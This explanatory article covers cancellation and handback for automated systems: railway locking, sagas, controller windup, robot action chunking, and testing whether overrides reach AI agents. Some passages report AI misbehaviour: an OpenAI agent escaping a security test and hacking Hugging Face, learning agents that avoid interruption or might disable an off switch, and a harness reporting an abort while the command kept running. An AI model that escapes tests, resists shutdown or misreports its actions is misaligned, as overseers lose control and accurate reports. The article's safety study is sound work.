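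Approach locking keeps railway points from moving in front of a train that may not be able to stop after its signal turns red. *Quick Release of Approach Locking* (Greaves, 2005), a design proposal for the railways of New South Wales, explains that the points stay locked until the train has had enough time to stop or is no longer approaching the signal. Where the design has to rely on time alone, the wait is 120 seconds. The documentation for SimSig, a railway signalling simulator, gives waits ranging from 30 seconds for a slow shunting signal to several minutes for a fast main line.

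RSSB's *Approach Locking and Train Operated Route Release* (1996) set the requirements in Britain until other standards replaced it in 2013. Railway Signalling Concepts' *Railway Route Release Circuits* lists the RSSB standard's three grounds for releasing a route after the signal has returned to red: equipment has detected the train past the signal and other locking protects its route, there is reasonable assurance that any approaching train has stopped at or before the signal, or there is proof that no train is approaching. The signaller's decision to cancel is not enough without one of these kinds of evidence about the train.

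That evidence can be wrong. Greaves wanted a quicker release because a two-minute wait at a busy junction delays the trains behind. The obvious way is to detect that the train has passed the signal, but the equipment can't easily distinguish a train on a section of track from an electrical fault there. The design he took forward therefore monitors two neighbouring sections just beyond the signal, and requires them to change in the order that a passing train would produce:

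```
both sections clear
first section occupied, second clear
both sections occupied
first section clear, second occupied      -> release the points
```

A fault is much less likely to imitate the whole sequence than to imitate a single change. Greaves acknowledged that some single faults could still release the points unsafely, but only through a more complicated series of events.

A cancel button often withdraws permission and releases whatever was reserved at the same time, but approach locking separates these steps. The signaller immediately withdraws the train's permission to proceed, while the track it might still need stays reserved. A company can similarly keep the money for a cancelled payment set aside until the bank confirms that the payment didn't go out. The trader in the earlier example did the opposite when he replaced 8,000 shares before he knew what had happened to them.

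### Sagas and compensation

Once an action has taken effect, the only remedy is compensation, which means taking another action to offset the effect. Longer software jobs often need compensation because some of their steps have already finished when a person cancels the rest.

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed a way to organise such jobs. A long database transaction can hold on to data for so long that it delays many shorter ones. They suggested splitting it into a sequence of smaller transactions, called a saga, and letting other work run in between. The database guarantees that either the whole sequence finishes or compensating transactions amend the part that did. If T1, T2 and T3 are the steps, and C1 and C2 compensate for the first two, the usual sequences are:

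```
nothing goes wrong:             T1, T2, T3
cancelled after step two:       T1, T2, C2, C1
```

The drawback is that other people can see and act on T1's result before the saga finishes, so a compensating step usually can't just restore the old data. Suppose a flight has 12 free seats. A saga books one, then two other customers book one each, leaving nine. If the saga's compensation restored the original 12, the airline could sell two seats twice. The compensation has to add one seat to the current number, making 10. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for programmers, warns against simply restoring the old data.

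#### A trip cancelled after the second of three steps

AWS illustrates sagas with a holiday booking that reserves a flight, reserves a car and then takes the payment. Suppose the traveller cancels after the car is reserved, the airline charges $50 to drop a reservation, and both companies have already sent confirmation e-mails.

| State when she cancels | What the system can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
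| The flight is reserved | Cancel the reservation | The $50 fee |
| The car is reserved | Cancel the reservation | The rental company may have turned away another customer |
| The e-mails have gone out | Send a correction | Someone may already have acted on the first message |
| The payment hasn't started | Cancel the step | Nothing |

The booking system should block the payment first, or it could charge the traveller for the trip while cancelling her reservations. It can then cancel the car and the flight. Programs often run compensations in reverse order, but Microsoft points out that they don't have to, and that some can run at the same time. If the airline's fee doubles at midnight, the system should cancel the flight before the car.

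Compensation can fail too. If the rental company's server doesn't respond, the booking system has to try again, so the request must be safe to repeat. Repeating "Cancel reservation 881" changes nothing, but repeating "Refund $50" could issue a second refund unless the request carries a key like the ones in Khan's SoundGate. If several attempts fail, Microsoft recommends alerting a person and including the details of the failure.

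The order of the steps determines how much a later cancellation can prevent. Because this booking takes payment last, there is no money to return if the traveller cancels after step two. Microsoft advises programmers to identify irreversible steps and run them only after all critical checks have succeeded. If one ticket in a trip is non-refundable, the system should buy it after everything else is settled.

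A failed step isn't necessarily a reason to cancel the others. In Microsoft's example, a customer has booked three flights but can't get a room at her chosen hotel. A system that automatically undid everything would cancel flights she may still want, and she might have to pay more to book them again. The system should offer her a different hotel and let her decide.

### Interrupting an AI agent halfway through a task

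*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), a white paper from OpenAI, gives an example of the same problem. An agent is arranging a meeting of five people, and somebody shuts it down after it has sent two invitations, leaving two people expecting a meeting that nobody is organising.

Shavit and colleagues suggested that agents prepare a fallback in advance. Here, the fallback could be a script that tells the two invitees that the agent has stopped and the meeting may not happen. It would also help if the agent crashed, for example because of an internet outage. The script has to run outside the agent, or it would stop when the agent does, and it needs an up-to-date list of who has received an invitation.

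They also proposed that users be able to stop either the whole agent or a single category of its actions, for instance by revoking its access to financial credentials. A stop should also apply to any other agents it has started. They expected fallbacks to get harder to maintain as tasks became more complicated, until carrying one out might require another agent. They accepted that a shutdown can sometimes do more harm than good, as when a malfunctioning agent is still helping in a life-threatening emergency. They left open whether users should be responsible for approving an action only if it comes with a fallback.

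The white paper's proposals were untested, but agents stopped partway through a task can now leave behind far more than two invitations. In September 2026, OpenAI told two members of Congress that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). A few weeks earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents had escaped from a security test and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. An agent that is attacking someone's servers should clearly be stopped immediately, even if that leaves some work unfinished. But an automatic shutdown may also interrupt an ordinary task at night, when no user is available to tell the invitees that the task has stopped, so a prepared fallback becomes more useful.

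### A rule for cancelling

The trading, machinery, railway and travel examples suggest a fairly simple rule:

```
when a person cancels a job:
    if stopping here would be dangerous:
        move to the safe state defined in advance
        block every step that doesn't lead there
    otherwise:
        block every step not yet past its commit point

    for each step in flight:
        ask the executor to cancel it
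        keep what it needs reserved
        find out what happened

    for each step that has taken effect:
        compensate, if that is possible and worthwhile
        report whatever remains
```

The system has to check for danger first because blocking even a step that hasn't started can cause harm. Suppose a job heats a chemical tank and then cools it. An operator who cancels the job while the tank is hot almost certainly still wants the cooling to run, but a system that emptied its queue would delete the cooling command.

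Engineers have to choose the safe state before the emergency, because it differs from one machine to another. The drum is safe when it is still and has no power, the tank when it is cool, and a train that can't stop in time when the points it runs over are locked. The EU AI Act requires a stop button to bring a system to a safe halt, which also works only if someone has defined what a safe halt is for that system. Engineers also need to set a time limit for reaching the safe state and provide a harsher stop to fall back on, as in the robot's category 1 stop.

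The label "cancelled" is accurate only for a step the system blocked before its commit point. The operator's screen should show a step in progress as "cancellation requested" until the result is known, because the step may still take effect, like the e-mail from a cancelled agent run.

### When nobody knows whether the action happened

The rule is hardest to apply when the system that sent an instruction never receives a reply. Suppose a company's software instructs its bank to pay a supplier $4,000, and the connection drops before the bank replies. An accountant then finds that the invoice was wrong and presses "cancel". The payment may have gone through, or the instruction may be waiting in the bank's queue or may never have reached the bank.

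If the software treats the payment as failed, it may release the money and send a corrected payment, which could pay the supplier twice. If it treats the payment as successful, it may ask the supplier to return money that never arrived. The rule treats the payment as in flight, so the software asks the bank to cancel it, keeps the $4,000 reserved, and checks the payment's status using the original identifier.

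| The bank's answer | What the software should do |
|---|---|
| Cancelled | Release the money |
| Paid | Ask the supplier to return it or credit it to the next invoice |
| Still processing | Keep the money reserved and ask again |
| No such payment | Ask the bank to refuse that identifier if it arrives later |
| No reply | Keep the money reserved and alert a person |

"No such payment" is the easiest answer to misread, because the instruction could still be travelling through the network, and the bank would pay it on arrival. A trader has the same problem if an exchange rejects his cancellation as "unknown order" while the order is still on its way. The bank's answer is conclusive only if the bank also records the payment's identifier as cancelled, or if the instruction's expiry time has passed by the bank's clock.

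Other answers can also go out of date quickly. *Order State Changes*, published by the FIX Trading Community, which maintains the FIX standard, includes a message for requesting an order's status. One possible reply is "pending new", which means the receiving system has the order but hasn't yet accepted it for trading. An order can also be rejected after the exchange has acknowledged it. The software therefore has to keep checking until it receives a status that can't change.

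The railway handles the same uncertainty by assuming that a train is coming until there is evidence that none is. This causes a delay of a few minutes, and the time limit works because engineers know roughly how long a train needs to stop. The company may have no comparable limit for its bank. If the bank doesn't reply and the supplier needs the corrected amount today, the accountant has to weigh paying late against the risk of paying twice. She may reasonably pay a supplier she has dealt with for years, who would return the extra money, but make a new supplier wait.

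## How should automation resume after a person has taken over?

Handing control back takes three steps: somebody releases the override, somebody re-enables the automation, and the automation starts new actions. Designers often combine these steps. On a BACnet valve, clearing the technician's slot does all three at once, because the valve immediately applies the command that the AI service stored in the meantime. Similarly, MCAS could move the stabilizer again five seconds after a pilot released the trim switch, without anyone's agreement.

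### Resetting an emergency stop

Machine builders have to keep resetting an emergency stop separate from restarting the machine. ISO 13850, the international standard on emergency stops, requires a stop to stay in force until a person resets it by hand, according to iTeh's copy of the 2015 edition. Until then, no start command may take effect on the stopped operations, and the reset itself "shall not initiate machine start up". Together, these rules also prevent the controls from storing a start command given during the stop and carrying it out on reset, because the reset would then start the machine.

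| Step | On a machine | With an AI agent | What the person should know first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the override | Unlatch the stop button | Remove the hold | The reason for stopping has gone |
| Re-enable the automation | Select automatic mode | Restore permission to act | The equipment and its data are in order |
| Start new actions | Press "start" | Let the agent act | What the automation will do first |

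In a plant with several machines, staff also have to reset an emergency stop at the button that somebody pressed, not from the central control room, according to Pilz's *When the emergency stop is operated on a machine*. This presumably makes it more likely that someone looks at the machine before it can run again. IDEC, which sells such buttons, advises users to find out why somebody pressed the button before they reset it.

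A supervisor on a large site can't walk over to a self-driving vehicle every time it stops. The European Union's machinery rules let a remote supervisor start such a vehicle only if she can see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the vehicle's protective devices work.

ISO 13850 also warns that an emergency stop doesn't count as protection against an unexpected start. A technician who reaches into the machine needs to isolate its power as well, because a colleague could reset the button and press "start".

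### What a feedback controller accumulates

A feedback controller begins moving the valve as soon as it is back in automatic mode, with no separate start button, so the safeguard has to be built into the value it starts from.

Many controllers work from the error, which is the difference between the measured temperature and the set point (the temperature somebody asked for). A common type, the PI controller, adds two terms:

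```
valve opening = proportional gain × current error
              + integral gain × errors added up over time
```

The second term, the integral, removes the small permanent error that the first would usually leave on its own. The integral keeps growing for as long as the error lasts.

Suppose a chilled-water valve is 40% open when a technician takes it over and holds it there. For the next 600 seconds, the room is 2 degrees too warm. The integral gain is 0.01 percentage points per degree-second. If the controller keeps calculating in the background, its integral term grows by 12 points:

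```
2 degrees × 600 seconds × 0.01 = 12 percentage points
```

When the technician hands back control, the valve jumps from 40% to 52%. These figures exclude the proportional term, which would add to the jump if the room were still warm.

Engineers call this integral windup. Normally the controller's adjustments reduce the error, and the integral stops growing. During the takeover, the controller's calculations had no effect on the valve, so the 12 points mostly reflect how long the technician was in charge, not how much extra cooling the room needs. After an hour, the integral would have grown by 72 points, and the controller would have calculated a valve position of 112% open. The excess shrinks only when the error reverses. With the room one degree too cold, removing even the 12 points would take 20 minutes.

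Control Global's *The power of external-reset feedback* describes windup in a steam-heated process. Operators started the heating by opening a separate block valve, but by then the controller's output had reached its maximum. The steam control valve stayed wide open until the temperature passed its set point, and the overshoot was unacceptable.

#### Tracking the manual setting

The usual remedy is to make the controller follow the person's setting while it is disconnected. Sala (2023), in *Controladores PID con “tracking mode”*, gives an equation that adds a correction to the integral term:

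```
change in integral term per second =
      integral gain × error
    + tracking gain × (actual opening - calculated opening)
```

In the example, the error raises the integral by 0.02 points per second. With a tracking gain of 0.1 per second, the correction cancels this increase once the calculated opening is 0.2 points above the actual one. The valve therefore moves by about 0.2 points at handback instead of 12.

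Engineers call this a bumpless transfer. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes a ready-made version, in which the controller's output starts from the operator's value. The course notes *Integral Windup and Bumpless Transfer* describe another approach, in which the controller calculates only the change from the previous valve position. If it reads that position from the valve itself, it keeps no internal running total that could wind up.

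A bumpless transfer removes the jump, but the controller can then move the valve away from the technician's setting. If the room stays 2 degrees too warm, the integral term opens the valve by 1.2 percentage points a minute, so the valve still reaches 52% after ten minutes. If the technician had a lasting reason to keep it at 40%, he should leave the override in place.

Caro's *PID Bumpless changeover* describes two ways to handle the set point when a controller receives it from another controller. The set point can follow the measured value during manual control, so there is no error at handback, or it can stay where the other controller put it. Following the measured value makes sense if the person has found a better temperature, and keeping the other controller's set point makes sense if they took over for a temporary repair.

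Sometimes a controller should resume from its last automatic output rather than from the manual setting. *Control System Applications* (2018), excerpted on a Taylor & Francis page, describes a plant that adds chemicals to control acidity and is fed by a pump that switches on and off. While the pump is off, the chemical valves should be shut and the controller in manual. When the pump restarts, the controller should begin at its last automatic output, because the manual setting would start it with the valves shut while feed is flowing.

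### Discarding, replaying or revalidating a queue

Commands can also queue up during a takeover. The system first needs to find out what happened to any command in flight, or it may repeat an action, as some agent frameworks do. It can then discard the queued commands, replay them in order, or revalidate each one against the current state.

| Waiting item | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Run chiller B at 70%" | Discard | The AI service can calculate a better setting from current temperatures |
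| "Open the valve 5 points further" | Discard | The technician has changed the opening it started from |
| A meter reading from 14:20 | Replay | The reading is still true, and the day's total would be wrong without it |
| A $300 refund | Revalidate | The shop still owes the money, unless someone paid it by hand |

Discarding queued commands is right when the automation can easily work out a new one. Suppose the AI service queued a chiller command every five minutes during an hour-long takeover. Replaying all 12 would start and stop the machine based on information up to an hour old. Discarding is also safer when nobody can tell what a command depended on, as long as somebody checks whether anyone was waiting for that command.

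Replay works for records of past events, which stay true over time. The records should keep their original timestamps and order, and each needs an identifier so that the system doesn't count it twice.

Revalidating queued actions before running them suits actions that fulfill promises to other people. A clerk who takes over refunds from an AI agent may have paid some of them herself. Replaying the whole queue would pay those customers twice, while discarding it would leave others unpaid.

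The system must also update the state after each item it accepts. Suppose an account holds $10,000 and three payments of $4,000 are waiting. If the system checks each payment against the original balance, all three pass and together overdraw the account by $2,000.

#### Releasing a backlog

Even valid items can do harm if the system releases them all at once. Suppose a payment service receives 50 requests a minute and can handle 60. After a two-hour pause, 6,000 requests are waiting. New ones keep arriving at the usual rate, so the service can clear only 10 old requests a minute and needs 10 hours to catch up.

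If the queue releases all 6,000 items immediately, most of them will wait long enough to time out. Programs that retry after a timeout then add more requests. AWS had a similar problem when EC2 tried to re-establish its leases after the October 2025 outage. Engineers can avoid this by limiting the release rate, sending urgent items first and dropping expired ones.

An electric motor can draw several times its normal current while it starts, so ten pumps that start together may trip a breaker that could supply all ten once they are running. A scheduler should start them one after another, even if every start command is correct.

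### Robots that queue their next movements

Some robots keep a very short queue of future movements. A large AI model processes the camera images and outputs a sequence of movements, called an action chunk, because it runs too slowly to generate each one separately. The model used in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) outputs 50 movements at a time, one for every 20 milliseconds, so each chunk covers one second.

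The robot can pause while the model plans the next chunk of actions, but pauses slow it down and change how it moves. If it keeps moving, the new chunk may not fit the old one. For example, the old chunk might steer an arm over an obstacle and the new one under it. Switching abruptly would jerk the arm, and averaging the two could send it into the obstacle.

Real-time chunking, a method from Black and colleagues, starts planning early and keeps the new chunk consistent with the movements the robot will make before the plan is ready. Their example has a chunk of 16 movements and a planning delay of four. The weights below, calculated from their formula, show how strongly the old plan guides the new one.

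| Movements in the new chunk | Treatment | Weight of the old plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Frozen, because the robot will already have made them | 1 |
| 5 to 11 | Open to change in response to newer observations | Falls from 0.71 to 0.01 |
| 12 to 16 | Entirely new | 0 |

The old plan therefore has less influence on movements further ahead. In tests on six real tasks, such as lighting a candle with a match, real-time chunking kept its speed under added delays of 100 and 200 milliseconds, while the pausing robot got slower. At those delays, averaging made the arms oscillate badly enough to trigger the robot's protective stop.

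Later researchers have looked for other ways to join the chunks smoothly. In *Start Right, Arrive Right* (2026), the model starts from random noise chosen to produce a plan that fits the movements already under way. *DiscreteRTC* (2026) covers models that build plans from discrete units.

#### What to discard when a person takes over

When a person takes over, the robot should not aim for smooth continuation. Black and colleagues don't discuss takeovers, but the structure of their method suggests what the robot should discard.

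The system should first discard the rest of the current chunk, including the frozen movements, so that a person's stop doesn't have to wait for them. These movements are frozen only because the model can't finish a new plan in time to change them, and the motor controller can still block them. On the real robot, about six movements were frozen, or 120 milliseconds of motion. With the longest added delay, it was about 16, or 320 milliseconds.

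The robot also has to discard any chunk that the model is still generating. In Black and colleagues' program, planning runs in the background, and the robot switches to the new chunk as soon as it is ready. If a person takes over during planning and the program only empties the queue, an outdated chunk will arrive a moment later. The robot can prevent this by recording the epoch number when planning starts and rejecting any chunk with an old number.

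After the handback, the model should plan from new camera images and the arm's current position, with the weight of the old plan set to zero. Otherwise the old plan would pull the arm back towards what it was doing before the takeover.

Discarding a plan doesn't by itself make the robot safe. The arms in the real tests used position control, so they could hold still between chunks. The simulated tasks used forces instead, and those robots couldn't hold a position. A walking robot that suddenly loses its plan may fall over, so it needs a simple backup controller to keep it balanced until the person has control.

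### When interruptions change what a system learns

If a system learns from experience, a takeover may affect its later decisions even if its queue is empty. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 1 for carrying boxes in from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. This reduces the average reward for outdoor work to about 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner cares more about the boxes outside. A more capable system might learn to disable the off switch.

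Deleting the interrupted trips from the training data isn't a reliable remedy. If people mostly step in when a trip is going badly, the robot would learn mostly from trips that went well.

Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as a forced change in the robot's own behaviour. A "policy" is a rule for choosing actions, and the interruption policy might be "stop moving". The robot then acts according to a mixture:

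```
chance of an action =
      θ × I × its chance under the interruption policy
    + (1 - θ × I) × its chance under the robot's own policy

I = how strongly the situation calls for an interruption, from 0 to 1
θ = the limit on how often the robot obeys, which rises towards 1
```

They call a robot safely interruptible if its own policy still approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

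#### Two learning algorithms

Whether a robot meets this definition depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that estimate how much reward each action will lead to. After every step, they update the estimate for the last action:

```
Q-learning: reward + discounted value of the best next action
Sarsa:      reward + discounted value of the next action actually taken
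```

If a person forces the robot to stop, Sarsa counts the forced stop as the next action, so the action before it looks worse. Q-learning uses the best available action, regardless of what the robot was forced to do. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain assumptions and that Sarsa isn't. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it updates its estimate with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one.

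The proof about Sarsa uses an example in which an agent can either stay in one place for a reward of 0.9 per step or earn 1 per step on a route where people sometimes interrupt it. Each later reward counts half as much as the one before. Without interruptions, the route is worth 2 and staying put is worth 1.8. If the agent obeys at least half of the interruptions, the route is worth at most 1.75, so an agent that takes interruptions into account stays where nobody will interrupt it.

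#### What the proof assumes

The result for Q-learning requires a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, which excludes a robot that can break itself permanently. The robot has to try every action in every situation infinitely often, and the guarantee applies only in the long run. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the owner has specified the rewards correctly.

The proof uses θ to let the robot ignore some interruptions, because if people always interrupted it at the same point, it could never explore what lies beyond. Under one permitted schedule for θ, with the schedule's constant set to its maximum of 1, the robot would still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps. A smaller constant would lower that share. But ISO 13850 requires an emergency stop to work at all times, so a real one has to act outside the learning algorithm, without depending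 on θ. The proof then no longer guarantees that the robot learns the best policy.

Even when this works, the robot learns nothing from being interrupted. That is fine if the person stopped it because of rain, but it is a problem if the robot was doing something harmful. The owner then has to teach it separately to avoid the harmful action, for example by changing the rewards. This is another reason to record why someone intervened.

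#### Later work

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes a set of simple test environments, including one where an agent can press a button to avoid being switched off. The paper likewise reports that Q-learning is indifferent to interruptions, but that policy gradient methods, a different family of algorithms, are not, although a simple modification sometimes helps. Orseau and Armstrong had left open whether such methods could easily be made safe. Developers often use policy gradient methods to train language models, so the result for Q-learning doesn't carry over to many of today's AI agents.

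*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the problem to several agents that learn together. Interrupting one agent can affect the others. For example, if people often stop one robot in a narrow corridor, a second robot that has never been stopped may learn to avoid the corridor.

*Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) places the problem within corrigibility, the wider aim of building AI systems that let their creators correct them. Safe interruptibility concerns what an agent learns from being interrupted. But an agent that can predict a shutdown from general knowledge might try to avoid one before it has ever been interrupted. Orseau and Armstrong's agents don't do this because they plan as if no interruption will come, but an agent trained on text about off switches may not plan that way.

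If a system doesn't learn while it works, this matters only when the owner uses records of the takeover to train the next version, not at handback.

### The order of a safe handback

Suppose the technician finishes repairing chiller A at 15:00 and wants the AI service to run the cooling plant again. The plant is still in manual mode, and the controller is refusing automated commands. A safe handback keeps them blocked until the last step:

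```
find out what happened to commands in flight at the takeover

1. read the current state and note its version
2. discard or revalidate everything in the queue
3. make a new plan
4. show a person the first actions and ask for confirmation
5. in one indivisible step:
       if anything the plan depends on has changed:
           go back to step 1
       switch to automatic and raise the epoch
       attach the new epoch to the confirmed actions
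   start them at a limited rate
```

The service reads the current state first because it would otherwise check the queue against old information. The technician should also report any changes that sensors can't detect, such as a valve he closed by hand. The service checks the queue before making a new plan because an old command could undo a new one. For example, if it plans to keep chiller B running while an order to switch it off is still waiting, the plan will fail as soon as the queue restarts.

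Confirmation comes after planning so that the person can see what she is agreeing to. A button labelled "resume" doesn't show her what will move first. For an office thermostat, a standing rule can replace a person's confirmation. The person who confirms should be able to see the area around any machine that could injure someone.

The last step checks the plan again because the person may take a while to answer. It also has to give the confirmed actions a new epoch number. The epoch rises when the plant switches to automatic, and the service made its plan before the switch, so its commands would otherwise carry the old number. Updating the number is safe only if the system checks the plan and switches modes in one step.

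At 15:00, chiller A is running again, so the old command to switch off chiller B would pass a simple check. But the afternoon has become hotter, and the new plan keeps both chillers on until 17:00. The technician confirms the new plan, and the plant returns to automatic control with chiller B still running.

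## How can a team test that an override reaches every pending action?

A safe handback, like the other safeguards described so far, works only if it applies to every route to the equipment. A team can test this by giving a copy of its system some work, stopping that work at awkward moments, and counting the actions that still take effect.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
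| Time to the last effect | Time of the last effect the stop should have prevented, minus the time of the stop command |
| Effects after the stop | Number of effects the stop should have prevented |
| Stale actions executed | Stale actions that took effect ÷ all stale actions |
| Valid actions voided | Valid actions the system withdrew ÷ all valid actions |
| Approved actions lost | Approved, still valid actions that nobody withdrew but that never happened ÷ all approved, still valid actions |

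Timing should start when the person presses the button, because a stop message can wait in a queue, as Yue's messages to OpenClaw probably did. If the team also records when the system accepted the stop, it can tell whether the message or the executor was slow. Effects that ought to continue, such as the cooling of a hot tank, aren't failures of the override. Effects already past their commit point should be recorded separately, since no stop could have prevented them.

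Few published studies count the effects that occur after a stop. *Airlock* (2026), a paper on containing faults among many agents, counted 9 tainted effects after the alert when 63 agents were spread over 16 sites, 59 with 32 sites, and 11 with 63 sites. The 32-site set-up did worst, so a team can't assume that a result from one size of system will hold for another.

The team also needs to compare a count of zero with a run that has no override. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), an AI agent checks a server's health and receives a halt after its first or second command. The experimenters count the commands it runs afterwards. They also run the same task without a halt, because an agent that had already finished would run no further commands either.

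The table includes the last two measures because a system that never acts scores perfectly on the other three. Deng and colleagues paired approvals with rejections for the same reason. A team that tracks only unwanted effects will tend to drift towards a system that never acts, and users who keep losing good work may well find a way around the control.

### Listing every route to the outside world

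To test an override, the team first lists every way an action can take effect. Working backwards from the equipment is easiest. Chiller B, for example, may take commands from the AI service, the daily schedule, the building's controller, a hand switch and perhaps a contractor's remote login. The team then identifies what can trigger each of these.

With AI agents, some pending actions are easy to miss. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) points out that an agent may have delegated work to another agent, scheduled a later action or started a program that keeps running without it. The agent may also have saved instructions that restart the work. Lu's most awkward example is a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Stopping the agent triggers that task, so the team has to disable the task first.

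An operator may also need the inventory during a real stop. *Airlock* reports that A2A, the protocol agents use to delegate tasks to each other, has no command that cancels all tasks. The operator therefore has to list the tasks and cancel each one, and any task missing from the list keeps running.

Software that runs in several modes needs a separate entry for each. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes tests of Crewroom, a desktop harness that Joshi built. Crewroom can run interactively, for a single command, or in the background, controlled by a window. Joshi ran every test scenario in two of these modes and found that 32 stored results and six test files for one mode had been failing unnoticed while the default tests passed.

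The team can check the inventory by disabling every listed route in the test copy and letting the automation keep trying to change chiller B's state. If the state still changes, the inventory is missing a route.

### Running the tests

#### Delaying and reordering messages

Many overrides work when every message arrives promptly, so the tests have to create delays. Holding a command at a chosen point is more reliable than waiting for an unlucky pause:

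```
1. the controller checks the command "switch off chiller B"
2. the test holds the command before it takes effect
3. the technician switches the plant to manual
4. the test releases the command

pass: chiller B keeps running
```

If the controller checks and acts in one indivisible step, the test can hold the command only before the check, and the controller will then refuse it.

The team should also deliver some messages out of order, some twice and some not at all. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), a benchmark for agents' tools, drops the reply to the agent after an action has taken effect, then records whether the software resends the original request, starts the action again as a new one, or checks the current state. The team could not tell a harmless repeat from a second payment if the log showed only "second request sent".

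Programmers can control the order of events completely by running the whole system inside a simulator. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, by Brooker and Desai, describes how Amazon's engineers do this. The simulator runs on a single thread and decides when each part of the system runs and when each message arrives. A test can therefore replay an ordering that caused a fault in the past.

#### Stopping at each stage

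In the next test, the team issues the stop at every stage of an action. For an agent, Joshi lists these stages: before a request goes to the model, while the reply is arriving, while an approval request is open, while a tool is running, and while the software waits to retry. The stages most prone to race conditions get 30 repetitions each.

The tests should number events in the order they occur instead of comparing clock times. Two events can occur in the same millisecond, so a test that relies on timestamps may count a request sent before the stop as one sent after it.

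#### Changing one fact at a time

To test invalidation, the team approves the same action repeatedly and changes one thing before each dispatch. For "switch off chiller B", the cases might be:

| Change after approval | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Chiller A goes out of service | Withhold the command |
| The plant goes to manual and back to automatic | Withhold the command |
| The AI service loses permission to control chillers | Withhold the command |
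| Someone renames a meeting room | Run the command |
| Nothing | Run the command |

If two facts changed at once and the system withheld the command, the team couldn't tell which change the system had detected. Once the tests of single changes pass, the team can test pairs of changes. The last two rows measure needless cancellations and lost work.

#### Restarting during a pause

Finally, the team kills the software while an action is waiting, then restarts it. The hold should still be in force, completed actions shouldn't repeat, and approved work should still be pending. Joshi recommends killing the software before, during and after a tool runs, and after it has saved two of three results.

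The team should also test restarting the system after a deliberate stop. Joshi warns that a marker meant for crash recovery can remain after such a stop, causing the restarted software to resume the work that the person cancelled.

### Judging by the affected system

A test should read its result from the system the action affects, such as the chiller's power meter or the bank's ledger. In one of Joshi's tests, a user interrupted a 30-second command. The harness immediately reported "aborted before completion", but in all three runs the command kept running and finished its work. A tester who trusted the message, or stopped watching after ten seconds, would have recorded a successful stop. When Joshi killed the whole engine instead, the command stopped too in all three runs.

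Only Joshi has assessed this harness, and three runs is a small sample. But the results are unflattering to Joshi, since of the 30 items on the paper's checklist, 11 held, 14 failed and five were not tested.

The observation period has to be longer than the slowest route takes. It also helps to have a separate program such as the independent verifier Lu proposes, which checks for running processes, pending tasks and unrevoked access. Neither the agent nor the shutdown software may edit the verifier's criteria or records.

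The team also needs to confirm that its tests fail when the override is broken. It can remove the epoch check from the controller, for example, and run the tests.

### What model checking adds

Even good tests try only some of the possible orderings. Two programs with three steps each can interleave in 20 ways, and three such programs in 1,680. Model checking covers every ordering in a small description of the system. An engineer writes down the possible states, the steps between them and a rule that must always hold, such as "no automated command takes effect while the plant is in manual mode". The checker explores every reachable state and, if it finds a violation, prints the steps that led to it.

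TLA+ is a widely used language for such descriptions. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025), a blog post by an engineer outside the company, uses it to model the October 2025 outage, in which a delayed Enactor restored an old plan and another Enactor deleted it. The model's rule was that the plan in use must never be deleted. The first version treated an Enactor's work as one indivisible step, so no race could occur. When the engineer split the work into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up, the checker found the race. A model can therefore miss a fault if its steps are too coarse.

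AWS built its own TLA+ model after the outage. AWS's written summary doesn't mention the model, but Craig Howard described it in a talk that December, listed in AWS's *best of reinvent* as a session on the DNS system behind the disruption. According to Kazuya's transcript, Howard said that an ordinary test might run a million times without producing the fatal sequence, and that if the test failed once, an engineer might press "retry", see it pass and blame the test environment.

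The model showed that the original design was correct. Small changes to the code over the years had introduced the race. Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025), an independent account of the talk, concludes that a model made at design time would not have caught the race, because it did not exist yet.

The team therefore had to compare the model with the code running on the day of the outage, and used Amazon's AI assistant, Q, to do it. Q found the differences that had led to the race. It also flagged harmless differences, such as the model having a fixed list of plans while the real system keeps generating new plans. The team later repeated the comparison to check the fix. The comparison is useful evidence but weaker than a proof, since an assistant can overlook a difference. When the team had Q search the logs for the cause of the outage, it picked out a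 failure that was actually an effect.

A team can also continuously compare the model with the running system. Brooker and Desai describe PObserve, a tool that AWS built in 2023 to check a system's logs against a formal description written in P, a language closer to ordinary programming than TLA+. PObserve can find a mismatch that no test anticipated, but only after it has occurred and appeared in the logs.

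### How much a run of clean stops proves

Suppose an override fails in a share p of stops. The chance that n independent stops all succeed is (1 - p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n)
p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about -3
```

| Stops without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
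|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Two-sided intervals give slightly higher upper limits on the failure rate than one-sided intervals, which is why Deng and colleagues report 3.7% for no failures in 100 trials and Khan reports about 0.4% for none in roughly 1,000.

After 300 stops without a failure, a team can reasonably claim a failure rate below about 1% under the conditions it tested. A company that stops its agents 1,000 times a year could still see around ten failures. If the team spread its 300 stops evenly over six stages, it tested each stage only 50 times and can only claim a failure rate below about 6% for any one stage.

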